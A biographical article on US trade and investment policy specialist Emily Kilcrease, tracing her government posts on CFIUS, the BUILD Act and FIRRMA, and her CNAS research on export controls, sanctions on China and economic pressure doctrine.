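# Emily Kilcrease: her career in US trade and investment policy and her work at CNAS

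## Who is Emily Kilcrease, and which government tools does she work on?

Emily Kilcrease is an American specialist in economic security policy, which deals with the national security risks of trade, investment and the movement of technology. She works at a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where she directs the Energy, Economics, and Security Program. Before joining CNAS in 2021, she was a civil servant, and much of her government work dealt with trade agreements and the security screening of foreign investment.

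Kilcrease's research covers the economic relationship between the United States and China, and what she calls economic pressure, meaning sanctions, export controls, tariffs and similar measures that one country uses against another. She has also developed wargames about economic conflict, according to the author's note in her *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026). Players in a wargame act as governments and respond to one another's moves. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views in her reports and congressional testimony are her own.

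Her CNAS staff biography, *Emily Kilcrease*, lists her posts in order. A 2017 federal fellowship profile, also titled *Emily Kilcrease*, has more on her early career.

| When | Where | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Until some time between 2013 and 2017 | Department of the Interior | Management intern, then manager of assistance programmes abroad, then policy adviser on trade |
| By 2017 | Department of Commerce | Coordinator of the department's foreign investment reviews |
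| By 2018 | National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy | Director for international trade, investment and development |
| Until 2021 | Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates and enforces trade agreements | Deputy assistant US trade representative for investment |
| From June 2021 | CNAS | Senior fellow and programme director |

Some of the dates are inferences. For instance, she represented Interior in trade talks with the European Union that opened in July 2013, so she cannot have left the department before then. The last move has a firm date because CNAS announced it on 22 June 2021, in *Emily Kilcrease Named Director of CNAS Energy, Economics, and Security Program*.

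She very probably still held the post in December 2026. CNAS listed her as director on 18 June 2026, when it posted Babcock's *Anthropic and Government Face off Again over AI* (2026), a Christian Science Monitor article that features her. In November, CNAS's home page, *Featured Reports*, carried a new commentary by Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri on Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

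### Export controls, CFIUS and outbound investment controls

Kilcrease's work often covers three government tools. Export controls apply when a product or technology goes to a foreign user. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses, and outbound investment controls apply to American investments in companies abroad. In *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, Kilcrease (2024) explained to the Senate Banking Committee how these tools fit together.

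An export control forbids the transfer of certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or requires the seller to get a licence first. The control still applies after the first sale, so a foreign buyer may need American permission to resell the item or even pass it to another company in the same country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in coordination with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Its 2023 budget was $191 million, part of which paid for work unrelated to exports. Licence applications peaked at about 40,000 in 2020, compared with 24,000 to 31,000 a year in 2014 and 2015.

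BIS can restrict exports of a technology by putting it on the Commerce Control List, which sets out the licensing policy for each item. It can also restrict exports to a particular customer through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The best-known organisation on that list is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment.

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, but companies could still sell it most commercial goods that they made outside the United States. In 2020 BIS closed much of that gap with a foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to a foreign-made product because its maker used American technology, even if the product contains no American parts. For example, the rule can forbid a factory in Taiwan from selling Huawei a chip made with an American machine. The rule cut Huawei's supply drastically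 because, as Kilcrease told the senators, virtually no chip in the world is made without American machines or design software.

In October 2022 BIS went further and restricted advanced chips, and the technology for making them, for China as a whole. The restrictions depend on how advanced the technology is. They apply equally to a Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory, because American officials had stopped relying on the distinction between civilian and military customers. Beijing has a strategy, which it calls military-civil fusion, of merging the two sectors.

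If an American distributor sells top-end AI chips to a data centre operator in Shanghai without a licence, export controls apply to the sale. CFIUS has nothing to review because nobody has bought a share of an American business, and outbound investment controls do not apply because the distributor is receiving money rather than investing it.

CFIUS covers the opposite flow. This interagency committee, chaired by the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign investments in US businesses for security risks. The intelligence community assesses each deal. If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions, which officials call mitigation. If no conditions would be enough, it can recommend that the president suspend or block the deal. In 2022 the committee reviewed 286 full notices and 154 short-form declarations, roughly double the number before Congress widened its powers in 2018.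 It attached mitigation agreements to 41 of that year's filings.

If a Chinese company bought a controlling stake in an American AI start-up that writes software and rents computing power, only CFIUS would catch the deal. No chip would cross a border, and the software might not be on any control list. When Kilcrease testified in January 2024, AI export controls covered little besides chips. The investment risks are that the new owner could read the company's internal plans and decide who gets to use its models, even if the technology never leaves the United States.

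CFIUS can review any purchase that gives a foreigner control of a US business. It can review smaller stakes that still bring influence or inside access only in certain kinds of business, including those that work with "critical technologies". The law defines that term by reference to the export control lists, so a gap in export controls can also become a gap in investment screening. An AI company that makes no chips might fall into that gap, which is one reason Kilcrease treats the tools as a set.

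Outbound investment controls, the newest of the tools, limit American investment in sensitive technology firms abroad, chiefly in China. When Kilcrease testified, President Biden had issued an executive order on Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, but officials were still drafting the rules. The Treasury Department runs the resulting programme, which took effect in January 2025. Congress gave it a statutory basis that December.

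The case for a separate tool is that no control list can describe certain kinds of know-how. Kilcrease used the example of a chip factory. Its owners need technical knowledge, which export controls can cover, but they must also manage long supply chains, keep skilled workers and find a commercial strategy that survives fierce competition. Few companies can do all of this. If an American fund bought part of a Chinese maker of advanced chips and sent experienced managers to advise it on hiring and suppliers, the fund would export no controlled item and no American business would change hands, so only an outbound control would cover the investment.

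### Why AI brought these tools to the fore

For most of the period after the Cold War, dual-use export controls were a subject for specialists and dealt mainly with items that had an identifiable connection to weapons. AI changed this because it depends on a physical product that a government can restrict.

That product is the advanced AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes these chips as the engines that power AI. Developers use them to train a model, which means adjusting it on huge amounts of data, and then to run it for users. People in the field call the chips' computing power "compute", which CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) describes as the physical infrastructure of AI. Unlike an algorithm, which an engineer can email or memorise, the GPUs in a data centre have to be manufactured and shipped.

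Supply is also very uneven. David Feith, who supports the controls, cited estimates in June 2026 testimony that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year. He compared this with a figure of about 6.89 million, roughly 43 times the higher Huawei estimate. Feith concluded that compute is China's main chokepoint in the AI race, but said the advantage would last only if policy preserved it.

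A physical product is easier to restrict than an idea, but people can smuggle it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through university purchases and others through resale routes in Southeast Asia.

Washington can also loosen the restriction. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that in January 2026 BIS issued a rule permitting sales of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the best American chips but well ahead of what China could get at home. The next day the president put a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, which effectively served as a fee on exporting them to China.

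By December 2026, a national security scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had revived several bills in Congress, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The bills would give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The evening news now covered the subject, which had once occupied a few hundred officials and trade lawyers, and Kilcrease was discussing it on Bloomberg television.

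### Education and the Interior Department

Kilcrease took a BA in government at Georgetown University, where she was in the department's honours programme. She then took an MA in international relations at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington, concentrating in international economics and development. She began her federal career in a management intern programme in the office of the Secretary of the Interior.

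In her first work abroad, she managed technical assistance programmes that helped governments in the Middle East and North Africa look after their natural resources, focusing on wildlife trafficking and the running of national parks. This work was also connected to trade, because the United States has free trade agreements with Morocco, Jordan, Bahrain and Oman that all include environmental commitments, and a government that cannot police its own wildlife trade will struggle to keep them. Her 2017 profile lists "trade capacity building", the usual term for helping a partner carry out and benefit from trade agreements, among her specialities.

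She then became a policy adviser in Interior's Office of International Affairs and represented the department in negotiations on two free trade agreements: the Trans-Pacific Partnership, among twelve countries around the Pacific, and the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, between the United States and the European Union. Neither took effect for the United States, because President Trump withdrew from the Pacific agreement in January 2017 and the transatlantic talks stalled at about the same time.

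USTR leads US trade negotiations, but it first settles the American position with other departments, including the Interior Department, which enforces laws that the talks can affect. Interior's Fish and Wildlife Service inspects wildlife shipments at American ports and administers the US side of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Recent American trade agreements have environment chapters in which each country promises to enforce rules of this kind, so Interior's officials know what the United States can promise and what it should ask of others.

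Interior also leases federal land for coal, oil and gas. American law can deny those leases to investors whose home countries refuse Americans similar privileges. Trade agreements usually promise foreign investors the same treatment as domestic ones, which would conflict with that law unless the negotiators wrote in an exception. Someone from Interior has to notice the conflict in time for them to add one.

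While at Interior, Kilcrease also spent a short temporary assignment in USTR's Office of Environment and Natural Resources, working on Peru's trade obligations to prevent illegal timber trade. The US trade agreement with Peru, in force since 2009, has a forestry annex that requires Peru to audit its timber producers and exporters. The United States can also ask Peru to verify that a particular shipment was logged legally. If the answer is unsatisfactory, American officials can refuse the wood at the border. This was Kilcrease's first job at USTR, and she later returned to work on foreign investment.

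## What did she do at Commerce, the National Security Council and USTR?

After leaving Interior, Kilcrease worked mostly on foreign investment. She coordinated reviews of individual deals at the Commerce Department, then worked at the NSC on American financing for projects in developing countries. At USTR she helped write new rules for screening investors and took part in trade negotiations. Civil servants rarely sign what they write, so her own official biographies are the main source for what she did in these posts.

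### Commerce and the steps of a CFIUS case

Kilcrease was Commerce's coordinator for CFIUS by 2017, according to her fellowship profile, *Emily Kilcrease*. CFIUS has nine regular members: the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, USTR, and the White House science office. Each member needs its own view of a case. Commerce usually has to ask several of its offices, because BIS knows which products need an export licence while the International Trade Administration knows the industry and its competitors. A coordinator combines their answers into one position for the department.

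Suppose a Chinese electronics company agrees to buy an American firm that makes sensors for drones. In most cases, the companies can choose whether to notify CFIUS. They have good reason to, because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor" that largely protects it from another review. If they don't notify it, CFIUS can examine the deal years later and the president can order the buyer to sell. Once the Treasury has a complete filing, it sends copies to all CFIUS members, and the review starts on the next business day.

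The committee then considers threat, vulnerability and consequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). In this example, the threat might be the buyer's ties to the Chinese military. The vulnerability might be that the sensors also work in missiles, and the consequence might be a more accurate Chinese missile. Commerce can help most with the vulnerability. BIS might find that some of the sensors need a licence for export to China, and Commerce's trade staff might find that no other American firm makes them. The Treasury runs each case with a second agency, which could be Commerce if the case depends on technology it knows well.

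If the review leaves a risk unresolved, the committee opens an investigation, which can end in conditions or a referral to the president. In this example, the conditions might keep the buyer's staff away from the sensor designs. A lead agency checks that the companies comply, which can take years. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 sets of conditions.

Congress changed the time limits in August 2018, so the process is now longer than the one Kilcrease knew in 2017.

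| Stage | Limit in 2017 | Limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-form declaration | Did not exist | 30 days |
| Review of a full notice | 30 days | 45 days |
| Investigation, if needed | 45 days | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances |
| President's decision, if needed | 15 days | 15 days |

A full case can therefore take up to 120 days, compared with 90 in 2017. *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, tells companies to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal, because they also need time to prepare the filing and discuss a draft with the committee. In 2025 companies filed 207 notices and withdrew 58 of them during the investigation. Most of those companies filed again, which restarted the clock.

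The committee's power goes beyond the deals that presidents block. Presidents had blocked only 11 by August 2026, the Congressional Research Service found, but in 2025 alone, companies abandoned seven deals because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms.

Kilcrease was at Commerce during a busy period for CFIUS, which received 237 notices in 2017, up from 143 in 2015. In September 2017, President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, a fund with Chinese state backing, from buying the American chipmaker Lattice. Whether she worked on that case is unknown. An independent record of her casework is unlikely to be found, because the law forbids the committee from disclosing what companies file.

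### The White House Leadership Development Program

Kilcrease was also a 2017 fellow of the White House Leadership Development Program, in which senior civil servants spend a year on projects that span departments. Applicants must be at GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, or an equivalent level. According to *White House Program Cultivates Cross-Agency Leaders*, an article from ATD, a professional association for workplace trainers, the original plan was for fellows to spend about 80 percent of their time on a work placement and the rest on training, including weekly sessions with experts and coaches. Fellows are then supposed to return to their agencies.

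The small programme chose 16 people for its first group in late 2015 and had trained 44 by August 2018, according to *White House Leadership Development Program Announces 2019 Cohort Fellows* (2018). It announced its 2019 fellows in summer 2018, so its 2017 fellows probably started in autumn 2016. The better-known White House Fellows programme is separate and does not accept civilian federal employees.

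Kilcrease's fellowship profile does not list her placement. Her next known post was at the White House, and based on the dates, she could have first gone there as a fellow.

### The NSC and the BUILD Act

At the NSC, Kilcrease was director for international trade, investment and development. NSC directors are working-level officials who try to get departments to agree on a policy for the president. She worked mainly on development finance, in which a government uses loans, insurance or investment to get private companies to take on projects in poorer countries.

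The American agency for this was the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), which had operated since 1971 under rules that Congress had barely updated. Conservatives often called it corporate welfare, and President Trump's first budget, in 2017, proposed closing it. About a year later, his administration asked Congress to create a larger replacement.

The reversal was mainly a response to China, whose Belt and Road Initiative was paying for ports, railways and power stations across the developing world. The White House wanted to offer an alternative. The reform also merged several programmes, which pleased the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget staff.

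The result was the BUILD Act, short for Better Utilization of Investments Leading to Development, which Trump signed on 5 October 2018. It created the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) to replace OPIC and take over some lending programmes from USAID, the foreign aid agency. The Congressional Research Service's *BUILD Act* sets out the main changes:

- The DFC could have up to $60 billion in outstanding commitments, compared with OPIC's $29 billion.
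- It could buy minority stakes in companies and projects. OPIC could lend, guarantee loans and insure investors against political risk, but it could not take an ownership share.
- It could lend in local currencies when there was a good policy reason.
- Congress authorised it for seven years, whereas OPIC had been surviving on annual extensions.

The power to buy shares mattered because loans don't suit every project. Another loan might bankrupt a young solar company in Kenya that already has heavy debts, while an investor who buys shares gets paid only if the company does well. Foreign development agencies had also been reluctant to work with OPIC because, as a senior lender, it was repaid first if a project failed. Congress was nervous about the government owning parts of private businesses, so it limited the DFC to 30 percent of the equity in any project.

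When CNAS hired Kilcrease in 2021, it credited her with launching the "interagency effort that resulted in the BUILD Act". The published histories of the law support part of this but do not name her. Saldinger (2018), in *How policy wonks, politicos, and a conservative Republican remade US aid*, reported that an unnamed NSC staffer pushed to start the process and brought in the budget office, OPIC, USAID, and the State and Treasury departments. A group of 12 to 15 officials then met roughly every two weeks and argued about how large the new agency should be and whether it should own shares.

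That staffer could have been Kilcrease or her colleague Jim Mazzarella, the NSC's director for international development. *CGD and the Creation of a New US International Development Finance Corporation* (Huie 2022), a case study based on 12 interviews, gives Mazzarella most of the credit inside the White House. He proposed saving OPIC when he interviewed for his job in spring 2017, and he ran the interagency process throughout 2018. Energy for Growth Hub's *Bottom Line Impact* also lists him among notable NSC staff, along with Nadia Schadlow and Clete Willems. Willems was the president's special assistant for international trade, investment and development, the same three subjects that appear in Kilcrease's title, so she probably worked for him.

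Huie interviewed Mazzarella and does not list Kilcrease among the people who helped with the study, which may explain why Mazzarella's role is clearer. Kilcrease could also have started the process and Mazzarella run it. She seems likely to have had a real part in the early work, but the claim that she launched it rests on her own biographies. If that claim is right, she was at the NSC by about autumn 2017, because the group was already meeting before Trump publicly backed the reform at a summit in Vietnam that November.

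Her biographies also say that she coordinated policy on women's economic empowerment. This work overlapped with the BUILD Act, which allows the DFC to run special programmes in that area. In November 2018, at an event marking the law's passage, Ivanka Trump said the new agency would be a key part of a White House initiative for women in developing countries. The initiative began in February 2019, but Kilcrease's exact role in it is unclear.

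The DFC has outlasted the political coalition that created it. In December 2025 Congress extended it through December 2031 and raised its limit to $205 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *DFC Reauthorization*. Its power to buy shares has been less useful than supporters hoped, because federal budget rules treated each purchase as an immediate and total loss. The new law creates a $5 billion fund to get around this, but Congress still has to put money into it. Where the DFC invests is also in dispute. Several of Huie's interviewees worried that it preferred easier deals in better-off countries, and the 2025 law gives it more freedom to work in rich ones.

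### Rank and duties at USTR

Kilcrease's last government post was deputy assistant US trade representative for investment, a career position rather than a political appointment. Deputy assistants rank just below the assistant trade representatives, of whom there are about twenty, each responsible for a region or subject. Above the assistants are several deputy trade representatives and then the trade representative, who has cabinet rank.

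The job was more senior than its title suggests. USTR is small by Washington standards, and its budget request for 2021 covered 280 full-time staff. *Lauren Mandell*, the law firm WilmerHale's biography of an earlier holder of the post, describes the deputy assistant for investment as the agency's lead official on investment policy. The deputy negotiates the parts of trade agreements that protect investors, such as promises not to seize a foreign company's property without compensation.

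Mandell held the post from 2016 to 2019, so Kilcrease presumably took over in 2019 or later. Daniel Bahar was then the assistant trade representative for services and investment and also represented USTR on CFIUS, according to Rock Creek Global Advisors, the consultancy he later joined. *Emily Kilcrease*, her biography for a congressional commission on China, describes her as the senior career staffer leading USTR's CFIUS work. Bahar may have spoken for the agency at senior meetings while she ran the day-to-day work. She also coordinated USTR's positions on export controls and security risks in supply chains.

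### FIRRMA and the new CFIUS rules

The largest change to CFIUS in these years was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). Until then, CFIUS could review an investment only if it could give a foreigner control of an American business. Members of Congress worried that Chinese investors could get what they wanted without control, for example by buying a small stake in a start-up and asking to see its research.

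FIRRMA gave CFIUS power to review smaller stakes in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and certain purchases of land near military bases, ports and airports. Congress left much of the detail to regulations, which the Treasury issued after working with the other member agencies. The main set took effect in February 2020. Kilcrease's biographies say she played a lead role in drafting the regulations, with a focus on critical technology and personal data. The regulations do not name the staff who wrote them, so this is hard to check, but the subject and dates fit her USTR post.

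For critical technology, one of the main questions was when to make filing compulsory. At first, this depended on whether the American business worked in one of 27 listed industries. In October 2020 the Treasury based the requirement on export controls instead, so it now depends on whether the business would need a licence to send its technology to the investor's country. A Chinese investor might therefore have to file for a stake that a Canadian could buy without filing. Kilcrease later examined this link between export controls and investment screening in her proposals for changing CFIUS.

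The rules had to treat personal data differently because almost every company holds some. They list types of data that a foreign government could use for blackmail or spying, including health records, private messages, location histories and signs of financial trouble. They generally apply if a business has such data on more than a million people or aims its products at American military or security staff. Identifiable genetic test results are covered regardless of the number of people involved.

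Suppose a foreign venture fund offers to buy 8 percent of an American company that makes an app for heart patients and has identifiable health records on 1.3 million people. The fund would get a board observer, who can attend meetings and read the board's papers but cannot vote. Before FIRRMA, CFIUS almost certainly could not have reviewed this deal, because the fund would not control the company. Under the 2020 rules it can, because the company has enough sensitive data and an observer seat is one of the rights that make a small stake reviewable.

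If the fund gave up the seat and took only its shares, with no inside technical information and no say over how the company uses its data, the deal would fall outside the rules again. Founders who want foreign money can therefore often avoid a review by offering investors fewer rights. That may be a good result, since the company still gets the money and the investor learns less.

In 2022 the Treasury decided that the new land rules did not give CFIUS jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. The Treasury has since brought more bases under the rules.

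### Talks with China, the EU, Japan and the UK

Kilcrease's biographies say she was involved in three sets of trade talks while at USTR but do not describe her part in detail. Bahar's biography says he oversaw the services, investment and digital parts of the agreement with China, so she probably worked on investment there too.

The Phase One agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, was a truce in the tariff war Trump had begun in 2018. China promised to protect intellectual property better, stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology, and open its financial sector. It also promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. In return, the United States halved one set of tariffs and dropped another it had planned, but kept most of the rest.

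Kilcrease's biographies mention enforcement as well as negotiation. The agreement has no neutral judge. Officials take a complaint to increasingly senior levels, and if they cannot settle it, the complaining country can impose tariffs or other measures. If the other country thinks this was done in bad faith, its only remedy under the agreement is to withdraw.

The results were mixed at best. China let foreigners take full ownership of securities and fund management firms, a change American banks had wanted for years. But it bought less than 60 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy, and the pandemic explains only part of the gap. In October 2025 USTR opened a formal investigation into whether China had kept its commitments.

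The work with the European Union and Japan, which began in December 2017, aimed to address Chinese subsidies and forced technology transfer by changing World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. In January 2020 the three sides proposed banning more kinds of subsidy, such as unlimited state guarantees and support for failing companies with no credible plan to recover. The WTO has not adopted the proposals, and its rules generally change only when all members, including China, agree. The talks did help build a shared view of the problem, and the ministers named export controls and investment screening in their joint statements as ways to stop forced technology transfer.

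The United States and the United Kingdom opened talks on a free trade agreement in May 2020, a few months after Britain left the European Union. Negotiators held several rounds by video that year but did not finish before Trump left office, and the Biden administration did not resume the talks. In May 2025 the two governments announced a much narrower deal, which lowered American tariffs on a quota of British cars and gave American beef and ethanol better access to the British market.

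## What has she done at CNAS since 2021?

CNAS announced Kilcrease's appointment on 22 June 2021. Its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, called her "uniquely suited" to lead the Energy, Economics, and Security Program because of her years in foreign investment and trade. Much of her research since then has examined when economic pressure works and how the United States could persuade other countries to join in.

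The programme studies how changes in the global economy affect American security and foreign policy. CNAS's *Energy, Economics & Security* lists a research team of five staff, including Kilcrease, and eleven adjunct fellows, outside experts who usually have other jobs. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) announced two more adjuncts. Sara Schuman had been USTR's senior trade representative for China, and Chris Kennedy had directed international economics at the NSC under both Biden and Trump. The programme also maintains *Sanctions by the Numbers*, a dataset on whom the United States sanctions and why.

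The Smith Richardson Foundation, an American funder of policy research, supported Kilcrease's April 2026 report on economic pressure. CNAS publishes a list of its donors every year and says it keeps full editorial control of its work.

### Sanctions on China in a Taiwan crisis

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it more urgent to know whether, if Beijing attacked Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims, the United States and its allies could punish China as they had punished Russia. Kilcrease's team was already running scenario exercises on economic conflict. In an article that CNAS (2022) quoted that June, she and two colleagues reported that China was more willing than the other players to use a wide range of economic tools.

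Her main answer came in December 2023, in CNAS's *No Winners in This Game* (2023). Kilcrease first looked for places where sanctions would hurt China more than they hurt the countries imposing them. She sorted the options into three kinds:

- **Denying technology.** China's main military shipbuilders buy almost everything at home, so foreign governments have little to withhold. Sanctions on its chipmakers could disrupt supplies that American companies need.
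- **Cutting off commodities.** Many countries sell oil and gas, and some of them would keep selling to China. Kilcrease suggested building on the price cap on Russian oil, which lets Western shippers and insurers handle the oil only if it sells below a set price.
- **Putting pressure on the whole economy.** This is where the United States has a clear advantage, because China still relies on the dollar for trade and finance. But China's banks are the largest in the world, and nobody knows how much damage would spread to other countries if Washington cut them off.

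Her team then ran a game to see how governments might use these options. It was set in the run-up to a possible conflict over Taiwan and covered the choices of the United States, China and other countries, according to CNAS (2023). The main difficulty was deciding how severe the sanctions should be. Limited sanctions seemed unlikely to change Beijing's policy, but the United States and its partners might hesitate to impose severe ones for fear of damaging their own economies.

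Timing made this worse, because governments would have to convince Beijing well before an attack that they would impose harsh sanctions together, but they usually find the political will only once a crisis has begun. Sanctions can also take months or years to have much effect. Beijing might therefore dismiss the threat and attack, even if the allies would have imposed the sanctions. Kilcrease concluded that sanctions alone would not deter China from war. She still wanted the United States to prepare them as part of a wider strategy, by planning with allies, hiring enough staff to enforce them, and saving the harshest financial sanctions for when they were really needed.

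Another exercise showed how quickly an economic conflict with China could escalate. Players made three moves, each representing a year, and a control team decided the results. In the opening phase, the American side changed its tariffs to punish China's high-tech sectors and expanded financial sanctions, and China restricted exports of industrial inputs. Teams mistook defensive moves for attacks, retaliated in kind and overlooked offers of rewards, according to Lawfare's *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China*.

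Games like these are better for showing how officials might misread each other than for predicting economic damage, because the predictions depend on the designers' assumptions. The report still drew interest in Congress, and the chairman of the House committee on competition with China and its senior Democrat both recorded remarks for the CNAS discussion of it.

The 2023 report left open which countries would join the sanctions. Kilcrease and James Crabtree, a London-based analyst, examined this question for Singapore, India and Germany in CNAS's *Whither the Coalition?* (2026). They interviewed people from each country and asked how they would respond to more Chinese harassment of Taiwan, a short conflict or a full invasion.

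Singapore would want to stay out, although its banks and ports would make it valuable for enforcing sanctions. India has territorial disputes with China but depends heavily on Chinese imports, so it has little to threaten Beijing with. Germany is a close American ally, but its exporters depend on China, and its government is preoccupied with Russia. None of the three liked the idea of sanctioning China before an attack, and none was likely to impose severe sanctions afterwards without strong American leadership.

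These findings weaken the case for sanctions as a deterrent. Allies could still threaten sanctions, but Beijing has less reason to believe threats from governments so reluctant to impose them. Kilcrease and Crabtree partly blamed the second Trump administration, whose tariffs and threats to allies had damaged trust. They recommended asking different things of different countries. Germany should match American sanctions, for example, while Singapore could help enforce them without adopting its own. Foreign companies might comply even if their governments did not, to keep their access to the dollar.

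### The 2026 study of economic pressure

Kilcrease's April 2026 report, *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, covers American economic pressure since the Second World War. She argues that the United States needs a doctrine for economic pressure, as the armed forces have for military power. This doctrine would be a shared set of principles that officials apply before and during each campaign. As evidence, she uses 20 cases in four groups, each rated by whether the United States achieved its stated goal.

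| Group | Cases | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older embargoes, such as those on Cuba and South Africa | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Modern sanctions, such as those on North Korea and Russia | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Technology controls, such as Cold War limits on exports to the Soviet Union | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tariff pressure, such as the recent tariffs on Europe | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The one success among the technology controls is the set of restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking in China.

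Kilcrease also judged every case on 11 criteria that experts often associate with success. Two concern the strategic context: whether the goals were clear and realistic, and whether military force was available. Six concern how officials built the campaign: whether it hit a real chokepoint, whether the target could earn relief by changing its behaviour, whether the pressure changed the target's political incentives, whether allies agreed, whether other countries had reason to cooperate, and whether the government enforced the measures well. The last three concern whether the campaign could last, given its international legitimacy, its cost to the American economy and the risk that other countries would find ways around American power.

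She does not add these factors up into a score, because one can outweigh all the others. North Korea, for example, faced UN sanctions and near-total financial isolation, but its rulers saw nuclear weapons as the best guarantee of their survival. No case succeeded when the United States acted entirely alone, but broad international support did not guarantee success.

She drew nine principles from these comparisons. In the three strategic ones, she recommends that officials write down three "theories" for each campaign. A theory of victory states the goal and explains how economic damage is supposed to produce a political result. A theory of failure sets out in advance what would show that the campaign is not working. A theory of restraint lists what the United States will not do, in order to protect civilians, allies, its own economy or its future ability to apply pressure.

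The other six deal with building the pressure:

- Judge the overall balance of economic power, rather than looking only for a single chokepoint.
- Win over any country whose trade matters to the target, including adversaries.
- Expect the target to adapt.
- Keep adjusting the measures as conditions change.
- Apply enough pressure to have an effect, but not so much that it hardens resistance or causes serious civilian harm.
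- Pay for the staff and planning that the campaign needs.

The last principle responds to the idea that sanctions are cheap. American financial institutions spend up to $60 billion a year complying with sanctions, while the government's main sanctions and export control agencies have a combined budget of about $500 million.

### How the three theories apply to Iran

Kilcrease counts Iran as a success before the 2015 nuclear deal and as a failure after the United States left the deal in 2018.

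Before 2015, Washington had a fairly clear idea of how its pressure on Iran would succeed. It wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, rather than to replace its government. Oil and gas brought in about 70 to 80 percent of Iran's export earnings, so Washington tried to reduce those sales. A 2012 law threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, but spared countries that steadily cut their purchases of Iranian oil. American diplomats negotiated these cuts with China, India, Japan and others, and asked Saudi Arabia and other producers to keep spare supply ready. Iran's oil exports fell by nearly half over a few years.

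The economic pain then led many middle-class Iranians to want a deal, and in 2013 voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised economic recovery and relief from sanctions. Two years later, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for that relief. Sanctions deserve only part of the credit, since American officials who took part said a credible threat of military strikes was essential.

Washington also showed restraint in the campaign, letting buyers reduce their oil purchases gradually because a sudden cut could have raised prices everywhere. It exempted food and medicine, but the exemption worked badly. Banks had seen competitors pay enormous fines, including $8.9 billion from BNP Paribas in 2014, and many refused even legal business with Iran.

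After 2018 the theory of victory became less clear. The Trump administration restored the old sanctions and added more, but it also wanted to curb Iran's activities across the region. The coalition broke up, China no longer had the same reason to cooperate, and Iran's oil exports recovered to more than 2 million barrels a day by the end of 2025. A theory of failure could have helped. Officials might have decided in 2018 that if exports recovered by a certain date, they would narrow their demands or try another approach. Instead they kept adding pressure, and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and began a much larger military operation in 2026. When the fighting disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, Washington eased some sanctions to hold down energy prices, reaching a limit that a theory of restraint would ideally have identified beforehand.

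Critics of the 2015 deal would reject the first rating because they wanted to end Iran's support for armed groups as well as limit its nuclear work, and the earlier campaign did not achieve both. Kilcrease avoids this dispute by rating each campaign against its stated goal, which seems fair but rewards governments for choosing modest goals.

### Limits of the 20 cases

Kilcrease describes her cases as a "representative sampling" of major campaigns, but she chose them partly to include different degrees of effectiveness, so we can't infer from her five successes in 20 cases how often economic pressure works. Two of the five are Libya, which she counts once for giving up terrorism and once for giving up its weapons programmes. By focusing on major campaigns, she also probably leaves out some of the easiest wins, in which a government gave in to a threat before sanctions began.

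The ratings measure whether policy succeeded, which may have little to do with economic pressure. Venezuela moved from "failure" to "mixed" mainly because American forces removed its president, Nicolás Maduro. Kilcrease acknowledges this and calls the ratings her own qualitative judgements, which she checked with other experts, including at a workshop.

Some lessons also have little evidence behind them. She writes that successful campaigns neutralised China's incentive to help the target, but only the earlier Iran campaign gave countries outside the American alliance system a real reason to join in. The advice is sensible, though one case can't show that it will work again.

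Getting a president to follow the doctrine would be harder. The Cuban embargo has lasted for more than six decades largely because lifting it would hurt a president politically at home, especially in Florida. Kilcrease acknowledges that a doctrine is useless if it is "just words on paper". She wants each administration to publish a strategy for economic pressure, and either the administration or Congress to require annual reviews of every campaign. Reviews would make failure harder to ignore, but they would not remove the political reasons for keeping a failed embargo.

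### Trade agreements with allies

Kilcrease's trade work considers what the United States can offer its allies as well as what it can demand of them. In March 2025, shortly before President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, she and Geoffrey Gertz, a senior fellow in her programme, brought trade experts together for a game that they described in CNAS's *Game Over?* (2025). The American team raised tariffs, then used them to negotiate deals with the European and North American teams. The deals lowered tariffs between the teams and set common policies for reducing their dependence on China.

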